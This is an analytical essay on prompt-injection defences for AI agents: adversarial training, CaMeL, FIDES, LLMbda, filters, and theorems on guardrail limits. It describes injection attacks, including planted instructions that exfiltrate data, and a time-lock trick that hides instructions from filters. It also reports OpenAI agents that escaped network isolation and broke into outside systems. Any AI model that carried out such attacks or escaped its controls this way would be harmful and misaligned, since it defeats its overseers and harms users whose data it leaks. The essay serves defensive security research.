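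In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on a larger collection of working injections can produce a weaker defence. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and the older RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attacks that neither copy had seen.

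The most successful of the three attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%. The larger collection left the model more vulnerable than the smaller one in three of the four combinations of model and training method. Training on it did not make the model more vulnerable than no training. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen model.

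He and colleagues propose repetition as the explanation. An automated attacker earns a reward whenever an injection works, so once it finds a successful trick, it can keep earning rewards by repeating it. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer could therefore score as varied by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of the same trick learns to resist that trick but remains vulnerable to others.

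To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, and reduced the descriptions to lists of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each list accounted for a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score for Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. These results fit the explanation, though the scores rely on another language model's judgement.

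The evidence for the main finding is weaker than "three of four" suggests. The largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each, and one of them is in the opposite direction. The experiment shows that a larger collection doesn't necessarily help, but it doesn't show that a larger one usually hurts.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives its attacker an extra reward for a working injection that uses a new strategy. It also trains the defended model to check each action against the user's request. Attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 62%.

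This result is much better than the earlier defences achieved against adaptive attacks, and it suggests that they failed partly because their training was narrow. But the same team built the defence and ran the attacks, and most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' own tests.

### What a lower rate is worth

Defenders of these methods rarely claim that they are guaranteed to work. The Meta-SecAlign paper describes its work as an initial step rather than a solution to prompt injection, and recommends combining it with filters and limits on what an agent may do. Wallace and colleagues also expected other safeguards around the model.

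Supporters of this approach can reasonably argue that a lower success rate is still valuable. Suppose each injected email has the same chance of working, independently of the others. If that chance is 50%, an attacker needs five emails to have a 97% chance of at least one success. At 2%, the attacker needs about 170, which gives the target many more opportunities to notice. An attacker may also have only one try, as an applicant sending in a CV usually does. Chen and colleagues note that the strongest attacks in their tests required access to the model's weights, which real attackers typically don't have.

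The calculation fails if the attacker can test injections on the model beforehand. Someone who has found one that works reliably can send it once, or to thousands of people who use the same model. A 2% success rate for old attacks is then a poor guide to whether the next one will work. An employer might still accept a CV screener that one applicant in 50 can fool, since someone will interview the candidate anyway. A company whose assistant can send confidential files would need to know how the model performs against a well-prepared attacker.

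### Separation in larger models

No one appears to have published a test of architectural separation on a model as large as today's leading ones. ASIDE's largest model had 13 billion weights. Researchers have trained the boundary into a larger model, the 70-billion-weight Meta-SecAlign, and commercial products use models trained on the instruction hierarchy. Work on architecture continues, for example on the attention mechanism in *Heads of Security* (2026). But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists stronger separation inside models as a research direction, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) qualifies the idea with "if attainable".

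Longer tasks are also an obstacle. ASIDE's tests used single exchanges, in which every token was clearly either instruction or data. An agent working on a longer task also reads its own earlier output. If it summarises a stranger's email and later consults the summary, it is reading text it wrote that includes some of the stranger's content, and the developer has to decide whether to rotate its tokens.

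## The case for enforcing the boundary outside the model

When an agent summarises a stranger's email, a program outside the model can record where the summary came from and refuse any action that depends on it. Security then depends much less on how the model interprets the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats any program a user runs, and enforce security rules in the software around it.

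### The model as an untrusted program

In such a system the model can only request an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. A reference monitor, a component outside the model, checks each request against a policy and permits or refuses it. The monitor, the policy, the operating system and the sandbox make up the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Designers try to keep this base small because they have to check all of it. The model and most of the tools stay outside it.

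One of the two old principles behind the design is least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. The position paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including one in which text hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to read secret keys and leak them through a network command. Claude Code needed the developer's approval for many such commands, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted this one. Under least privilege, the assistant would not have had the command unless its current task required network access.

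Complete mediation means that every request passes through the monitor. A recent incident at OpenAI shows how hard this is. During internal training and testing, with some safeguards off, OpenAI restricted its agents' direct network connections but let them download software packages through a shared service. The agents used the service to make other internet requests and to communicate between runs that OpenAI meant to isolate. They broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, although no outside attacker was directing them.

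*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this incident to how OpenAI applied the principle, which left the package service as an unguarded path. Some people instead take such incidents as evidence that ordinary software can't contain a capable model. The paper seems right about the cause, but a large organisation may have many services like the package service, and the paper concedes that finding and guarding them all is difficult.

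Explicit rules have an advantage over training. If the monitor works correctly, removing an action from the permitted list can't make a previously forbidden action possible, whereas retraining a model to avoid one action might make it take others it previously refused.

### One request, two models

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send the report to the address in Bob's email", and the email quotes a stranger's message that says to forward the whole inbox. An ordinary agent may obey the stranger's instruction.

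Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting this work between two models. The planner model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never sees the email. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes work between them:

1. The planner model asks for Bob's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only that name.
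2. The planner asks for the address in `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner asks to send the report to `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the address and sends it.

The instruction to forward the inbox now reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. That model might repeat the instruction in its answer, but the controller would put the answer in the address field without showing it to the planner. Willison made an exception for answers chosen from a fixed list of categories, which the controller can show to the planner after checking that they are on the list.

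Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that shows untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. It also assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy, but someone could trick the user into pasting in a stranger's text.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap in the pattern. The stranger's message can make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of the one Bob gave. The assistant then follows exactly the steps the user asked for but sends the report to the wrong person. The attacker has changed a value without changing the plan, as the Tymshare customer did when he supplied the name of the billing file.

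### CaMeL's plan and labels

The DeepMind team designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close that gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works. Before the system fetches any data, the planner model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's email, the program might look like this:

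```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the report", email)
report = get_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The email may contain a stranger's text, so its label marks it as untrusted. The address came from the email, so it gets the same label, even though the quarantined model produced it.

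Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for `send_email`, which might require a trusted recipient. The address fails that test, so the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the user to approve it. If the user's policy listed the address as a known contact, the interpreter would send the report without asking. Another rule can check whether the recipient is allowed to read the report.

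The label can't show whether the address is correct, because Bob's real address and the stranger's would both carry it. As with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund, CaMeL needs information from another source, such as an address book or the user.

The table shows what an attacker who controls part of an email could still do under each design.

| Attacker's aim | Ordinary agent | Two models | CaMeL with a suitable policy |
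|---|---|---|---|
| Add an action, such as forwarding the inbox | Possible | Blocked by the plan | Blocked by the plan |
| Change the address for the report | Possible | Possible | Blocked, or referred to the user |
| Distort a summary the user asked for | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Designs for narrower jobs

Many applications don't need an assistant that can attempt any task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that limit what an agent can do. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The six include the two-model pattern and a pattern in which the agent writes a program, which includes CaMeL.

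The most restrictive design uses the model to choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it their results. A customer-service bot might only be able to link to the customer's last order or the password settings. A looser design fixes the list of tool calls in advance but lets the agent read what the tools return. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, an injection in the calendar can't add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

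A third design suits large collections of documents. The system gives each document to its own isolated model, which returns something simple, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer. The system then combines the answers. In CV screening, hidden text in one CV couldn't affect how the system reads the others.

The remaining design deals with hostile users. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a discount, the system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes the reply, so the persuasive text can't influence the price.

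These designs protect an application by making it less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

### Noninterference

CaMeL belongs to an older field called information-flow control, in which software labels each value and checks a value's labels before using the value. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the two standard kinds of label. An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret.

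A value made from several others takes the most restrictive of their labels. Combining trusted and untrusted text gives untrusted text, and combining public and secret text gives secret text. Labels can also list who may read a value. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

The strongest guarantee in this field is noninterference. For integrity, it means that changing untrusted inputs can't change trusted results. If the assistant handles the same request twice, with different text in Bob's email each time, anything it labels as trusted must come out the same. For confidentiality, it means that changing a secret can't change anything public.

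Noninterference requires more than preventing copies of secret data. Suppose an agent writes to a supplier only when the company's bank balance is above a certain level. The message never mentions the balance, but the supplier learns something about it when the message arrives. Computer scientists call this transfer of information through a decision an implicit flow.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES stops direct copying but allows some implicit flows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is designed to show the planner as much as possible without exposing it to untrusted text. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the label of the conversation so far. If the result would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.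 Otherwise, the planner reads the result itself.

Planners sometimes need to know what a variable contains. If a user says "complete the tasks due today", the planner can't plan the work without reading the list. FIDES lets the planner ask a quarantined model about the contents and specify the form of the answer. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer to affect an important action, because it carries at most one bit of the attacker's influence, and refuse a free-text answer, which could contain a new injection.

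FIDES can also apply different rules to different parts of a tool call. For a call that sends a message, it can require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient depend only on trusted data, while allowing the text to come from an untrusted web page.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, under which secrets can't be copied directly into public places. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls might still infer something about a secret. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid any tool with public effects once the agent had used a tool that might read a secret.

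### LLMbda's machine-checked guarantee

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for writing agents. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running.

LLMbda also labels the conversation with the model. Once untrusted text enters a conversation, every later reply counts as untrusted. A program can open a separate conversation, clear its history, ask the model to read an email there, and then return to the original conversation. Programmers can therefore build the two-model pattern from these operations, so it doesn't have to be fixed in the system's design.

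The guarantee has to allow for chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It also allows untrusted input to affect whether the program finishes. Suppose an agent has to produce a trusted decision on a payment, and someone changes an untrusted email between two sets of runs:

| Text in the email | Approve | Reject | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% |
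| Changed | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The test adds up the higher probability of each decision across the two cases. Here these are 60% for "approve" and 40% for "reject", which total 100%, so a single set of probabilities could cover both cases. The unfinished runs could explain the difference if some would have ended in approval and others in rejection. If the changed email had produced 30% approvals and 60% rejections, the higher probabilities would total 120%, and the email would have influenced the decision itself, which the theorem rules out.

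A limit on the attacker's influence follows from this. The total variation distance between the two sets of decisions can't exceed the average probability of not finishing:

TV ≤ ½ (first probability of not finishing + second probability of not finishing)

In the example, both sides equal 10%. If the program always finishes, the limit is zero, and the email has no effect on the decision.

The proof uses an imaginary version of the program that replaces every step affected by the untrusted data with a blank. The blank is the same whatever the email contains, so this version behaves identically in both cases. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so its probability of producing each trusted result is at least as high. These probabilities are the single set that the test requires.

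Garby, Gordon and Sands wrote both the interpreter and the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The theorems apply to that interpreter, so there is no separate working version where a programmer could introduce a mistake.

This precaution was worthwhile, because Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Sometimes a secret determined whether CaMeL skipped a step, but CaMeL still labelled the affected value as public. An operation that inserted untrusted text into a longer string made that text count as trusted. CaMeL also restarts failed plans from code outside the tracked interpreter, where labels offer no protection. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal a little about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

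The LLMbda team's agent, Randori, avoids the restart problem by testing draft plans in an artificial copy of its environment, where the tools return invented data that an attacker can't have written. It can therefore safely use the error messages to correct the plan before running it on the real data.

LLMbda also lets programmers deliberately relabel an untrusted value as trusted, an exception called endorsement. A program might ask a quarantined model to sort an email into one of five categories, then endorse the answer for use in a subject line. A second theorem guarantees that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets. It doesn't guarantee integrity, because once a plan endorses a stranger's payment instructions, the system treats them as trusted.

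### Security and usefulness in tests

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. They combined 16 user tasks with 9 injections and ran each combination three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

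An agent that planned before reading the data was already safe from most of the other attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations the injection needed a tool that the user's task didn't require. The remaining 47 combinations are a better test of the labels, and attacks succeeded in 2 of the 423 runs on them.

The team also ran CaMeL on the same tasks. The table shows how many of 48 runs without an attack completed the user's task correctly.

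| System | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 36 (75%) | 31 (65%) |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 (67%) | 34 (71%) |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 (38%) | 18 (38%) |

With its policy checks on, CaMeL completed only slightly more than half as many tasks as it did without them. The security gain on the AgentDojo benchmark was small. Without the checks, 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished were successful attacks, and with them none of 588 were. But AgentDojo uses a fixed list of injections, and an attacker who focused on changing values inside legitimate plans would probably have succeeded more often without the checks.

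Randori completed more tasks under its checks partly because its planner could use endorsement. Without endorsement, it completed 26 runs instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and 30 instead of 36 with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus. No attack succeeded in that configuration. The comparison with CaMeL is also rough, because the margin of error with 16 tasks is about 20 percentage points.

CaMeL's designers reported a much smaller loss. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's intended scope succeeded, though it used nearly three times as many tokens. The banking tasks may be unusually hard for CaMeL because many of them require the agent to act on untrusted documents.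 But losses also occur with other systems and tasks. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without policies and 8 with them.

FIDES stopped every AgentDojo injection its policies were meant to cover. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every planner in the study, including FIDES, so separating the models wasn't enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when it used the reasoning model o1.

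### When agents give each other instructions

Companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a lead agent used a database agent to look up information on job applicants, then used a notification agent to send a colleague a summary. Each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

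The database agent and the lead agent both treated the planted text as data and kept to their plans. The lead agent then put the summary into its instructions to the notification agent. The notification agent treats such messages as coming from its user, so its planner model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address. No agent broke its own rules, but the text lost its label as data when it passed from one agent to the next.

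The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving planner reads the instruction, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering it. The data keep their labels and stay hidden from the planner. This is close to a parameterised query, except that a language model writes the fixed part.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate was 36.1% against GPT-4.1 and zero against GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 result may be due more to the attacks being fixed than to the model.

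None of these tests used security policies, so they measured only whether an attacker could add steps to the plan. An attacker could still alter the data or influence which branch of the plan the agent followed.

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better planners seem to cope better with having to write a program before seeing the data.

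### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it may block the last step after carrying out all the others. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a finite-state machine, with a state for each point in the program, then uses a model checker to search every path through the machine for one that breaks a rule.

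The plan for Bob's email would fail immediately if the rule required a trusted recipient, because the checker can determine that the address will come from the quarantined model, whatever the email contains. The checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planner model can then write a different plan.

CaMeLoT can express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that aren't available in advance, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those policies during the run. CaMeLoT also treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, which keeps the analysis finite but can make it reject a safe plan.

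Checking the whole plan makes new kinds of rules possible. A company's security team might require an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer, or to eventually close every incident it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans that broke such rules. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL couldn't express them.

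### Who writes the rules and the labels

A monitor can enforce a policy perfectly and still permit something the user would have forbidden. "Don't share sensitive data" is clear enough to an employee, but a program needs a definition of "sensitive" and a list of the people who count as outsiders. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can set its permissions in advance, but an agent gets a new task with each request and may unexpectedly need another tool halfway through.

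A language model could translate each request into a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that this would put a model back into the trusted computing base, and nobody could prove that it had written the right rules. The paper treats reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable policies as an open research problem.

Someone also has to assign the first labels correctly. Narisetty and colleagues point out that every system they reviewed depends on this, and that most trust whatever the user types. Labels can be too cautious as well. Nobody yet knows how to tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the answer has to take the labels of everything the model read. In a long task, nearly every value may end up labeled untrusted and secret, and the labels then no longer distinguish one value from another.

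Systems often ask the user to decide uncertain cases, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. Even Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through security policies.

### Attackers who know the policy

Most of the evidence for these systems comes from fixed lists of attacks, as did the early evidence for the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. But a fixed rule should be harder to overcome than trained behaviour, because rewording an injection doesn't change its label. An attacker would have to find a gap in the tracking, achieve the goal through permitted actions, or influence whoever writes the policy.

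In Progent, ordinary code checks each tool call, but a language model writes and updates the rules. Narisetty and colleagues tried to influence that model with injections that presented the harmful action as a routine, authorised step, hoping the model would add it to the permitted list. This adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack, which succeeded 4.2% of the time with Progent and 25.8% without it.

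The result is encouraging but limited. The researchers work for a company that builds this kind of defence, and they tested one attack template on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The disguise may also have made the agent less likely to follow the injection. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

### Harm without a forbidden action

All these systems control what an agent does, but some attacks work without any unusual action. If the user asks for a summary of Bob's email, injected text can make the quarantined model report falsely that Bob has cancelled a contract. The labels will correctly mark the summary as untrusted, but the system is still allowed to show it to the user, who might then cancel the contract in person. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope.

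An attacker can also use an injected summary to get the user to do what the agent can't. Willison gave the example of an assistant that displays private data as a block of seemingly meaningless characters and invites the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture. Because the user sends the data, the assistant only needs to be able to display text.

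## Whether a filter can recognise hostile text

A reference monitor would let a false summary through, so catching one would require a program that reads the text and judges it. Many developers already use such programs, called filters, detectors or guardrails. A typical filter is a small language model that scores everything an agent's tools return and drops whatever looks like an injection before the agent reads it. Filters are easy to install because neither the agent nor its model has to change.

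A filter can fail by missing an injection or by blocking harmless text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured both kinds of error for fifteen detectors. The table shows the share of injections that each of four detectors caught when Liu set it to flag about 1% of harmless texts. The τ-bench tests simulate customer service for a retailer and an airline.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
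|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 texts from there. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside a tool's output. It caught 52% of the texts containing those attacks and 56% of the texts containing the nine it had not been trained on. It had apparently learned to recognise a familiar kind of document more than hostile instructions in general. At its normal setting, PIGuard also flagged a banking tool's message "Password updated", and it would have stopped 60% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack. Horizon-Labs, whose training texts resembled the output of agents' tools, would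 have stopped none of them.

Liu used only fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks would lower the detection rates, and better training would presumably raise them. Several researchers have asked whether any amount of improvement could produce a filter that is always right.

### Judging a program by its text

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what programs will do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies it to filters for language models. The paper mainly covers users who try to get forbidden material, such as malware, out of a model. Since models can write programs, a filter may have to block programs that behave in a forbidden way, and no algorithm can block all of these without also blocking some harmless ones.

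Glukhov and colleagues accept that this result doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce texts of limited length. They therefore add an argument that also works for short texts. A forbidden text is still harmful after encryption if the reader can decrypt it, and any harmless sentence stands for a forbidden one in some code. A filter that has to allow for every code the reader might know must therefore either pass every text or block every text.

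The argument is valid, but it relies on a very strict standard for filters, under which "The cat sat on the mat" would count as forbidden because two people might have agreed that it meant something else. The argument is also weaker for prompt injection, where the reader is a particular model and a code is useless to the attacker unless that model can decode it.

A user can also ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. A filter that sees one piece at a time can't detect this. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and rely on measures such as access control.

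NIST, the US standards agency, has promoted a different proof. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. In its announcement (2026), NIST presents the proof as showing that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt.

The proof doesn't establish this. It shows that, for a forbidden prompt *x*, the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n*" is unprovable, where *n* is some large number. But a filter doesn't need the length of those algorithms to block *x*. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many of these prompts, as the proof requires, yet a simple word search catches them all. NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare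 to recover quickly. This advice is sensible, but the results of adaptive attacks support it better than the theorem does.

### When a perfect guard exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Ahmed Amer, Loren Kinczel and Darrell Long give an exact condition for a perfect filter. They define three things:

- A generator is a program that turns a prompt and some random choices into an output. It is full if every finite string is a possible output.
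- A policy is a set of forbidden outputs. It is decidable if some algorithm can tell, for every string, whether the string is in the set.
- A guard is an algorithm that sees the prompt and the output and always decides whether to block or pass the output. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

Amer, Kinczel and Long prove that an exact guard exists for a full generator when the policy is decidable, and only then. Under an undecidable policy, any guard will get infinitely many strings wrong. A guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that passes every permitted output also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

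An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a particular string is forbidden. They try combinations of prompt and random choices one after another until the generator produces the string, which must happen eventually because the generator is full. They then run the guard on that prompt and string, and its output correctly shows whether the string is forbidden. This procedure would decide the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact guard.

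A guard must make infinitely many errors. If it were wrong about only 500 strings, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of those 500 corrections, but no algorithm can be exact. Using a language model as the guard doesn't help, since it is also an algorithm.

A ban on certain phrases is a decidable policy. A finite-state machine, like the one that recognises PINs, can find any phrase on the list in a single pass through the text.

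Whether a program would delete a company's backups is undecidable. Given any program, we can write another that simulates it harmlessly, then deletes the backups if the simulation stops. The new program is dangerous exactly when the original halts, so a guard that judged every such program correctly would solve the halting problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more concrete example. A program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but the conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026. Running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but no method can supply a safety proof for every safe program.

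### Watching actions instead of reading text

A monitor checks each action just before a program performs it, and can stop the program. If the policy forbids deleting the backups, the monitor only has to compare each action with that one. Amer, Kinczel and Long prove that the monitor is exact for this policy, meaning that it prevents every deletion and never stops a program that would have left the backups alone. No guard can always determine from a program's text whether the program will attempt the deletion, because that requires predicting what the program will do.

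Monitoring actions works only if somebody has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop all of them. OpenAI's unguarded package service did not meet that condition. The harm must also lie in the action itself. If the policy instead forbids sending anyone a dangerous program, the monitor has to read each file and judge whether it is dangerous, because sending a file is an ordinary action. This is the same problem the guard faces, and no monitor can enforce an undecidable policy of this kind exactly.

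A program's clean record doesn't prove it safe either, since its next action may be forbidden. Pérez-Acle shows that rules about secrecy are harder still. Whether a report reveals a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different, and one run can't show that. Comparing two runs may not settle it, because reports that match so far may differ later, and a program that has stopped producing output may only be slow. LLMbda can guarantee noninterference without judging arbitrary programs because its designers built the checks into the language.

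### How much of this applies to prompt injection

The guard theorem is about a model's output, while an injection filter checks its input. Similar reasoning applies to inputs, because an attacker can write any string, but it leads to the same conclusion only if the set of hostile inputs is undecidable. Amer, Kinczel and Long prove undecidability only for a reader with unlimited time and memory that perfectly carries out any program encoded in a message. They say explicitly that an agent doesn't fit this description just because it reads documents.

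To find out whether an email will make an assistant call its "send" tool, a developer can disconnect the tool, run the model on the email and check whether the output includes a call to it. If the software chooses tokens at random, the developer can repeat the run with the same random choices, or in principle calculate the probability of every possible reply. A real model reads and writes a limited number of tokens at each step, so the calculation always ends and the question is decidable.

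A limit on length also changes the guard theorem's conclusion, because only finitely many outputs are then possible. An exact guard therefore exists, if only as an enormous table that lists the verdict for each output. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can fill in the table for every length limit.

Even without a limit on length, the theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate. Suppose a guard has a very long list of permitted outputs and blocks everything else. If the list covers all but one in a million of the outputs that occur in ordinary use, the guard stops everything forbidden and hardly ever blocks anything by mistake. It still misjudges infinitely many strings, but almost nobody encounters them. Similarly, in Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare unless someone constructed them deliberately.

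An attacker will construct them deliberately, so a low average error can be misleading. Amer, Kinczel and Long give a simple lower limit for the cost:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets something forbidden past the guard, and λ is the minimum cost of a success. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs at least £10,000, the expected loss is at least £5 per use. The guard's performance on ordinary text does not affect this figure. The formula also applies to decidable policies.

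Running the model shows whether an email triggers a tool call, but not whether the call is hostile. If the email asks for an invoice and the assistant sends it, the user may have wanted that. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to tell the difference. Before each tool call, the system repeats the step with the outside text rewritten to weaken any commands but keep the facts. If the agent no longer makes the call, the system attributes the original call to an injection and blocks it.

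Fixed attacks never succeeded against AttriGuard. Attackers who knew the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% or more for other defences that had done well against fixed attacks. AttriGuard used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent and completed about 3% fewer tasks. Its developers don't claim that it is provably robust, and they exclude cases where the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a related system that compares several reruns, including some with the user's request masked.

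More computation doesn't help when the agent lacks the necessary information. It could analyse Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund request any number of times without learning whether the head of department had approved it.

### A filter weaker than the model it guards

An undecidable question is one that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, however much computing power is available. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit can turn such a question into one that an algorithm can answer, but too slowly to be useful. If a rule covers only a program's first million steps, a checker can run the program for a million steps and see whether it breaks the rule. But any checker that is always right must do nearly that much work for some programs.

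*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar obstacle for filters. Its proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which the maker can create quickly but others can solve only after a set amount of computing. In the original version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't speed it up. The maker knows the prime factors of *n*, which provide a shortcut.

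Ball and colleagues prove that, for any filter that runs significantly faster than the model, an attacker can produce hostile prompts that the filter can't distinguish from ordinary ones. The attacker locks an instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, which the model has time to solve and follow but the filter doesn't. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe. A slower filter might still recognise the prompts, because the obstacle is computing time rather than undecidability.

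The theorem establishes only that some models can't be protected by a faster filter. Ball and colleagues designed their model to solve the puzzles, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that an outside supplier's filter has to work for any model, and that flaws cryptographers once thought artificial have later led to real attacks. A developer who needs to protect one known model has an easier task, and the theorem doesn't rule out success.

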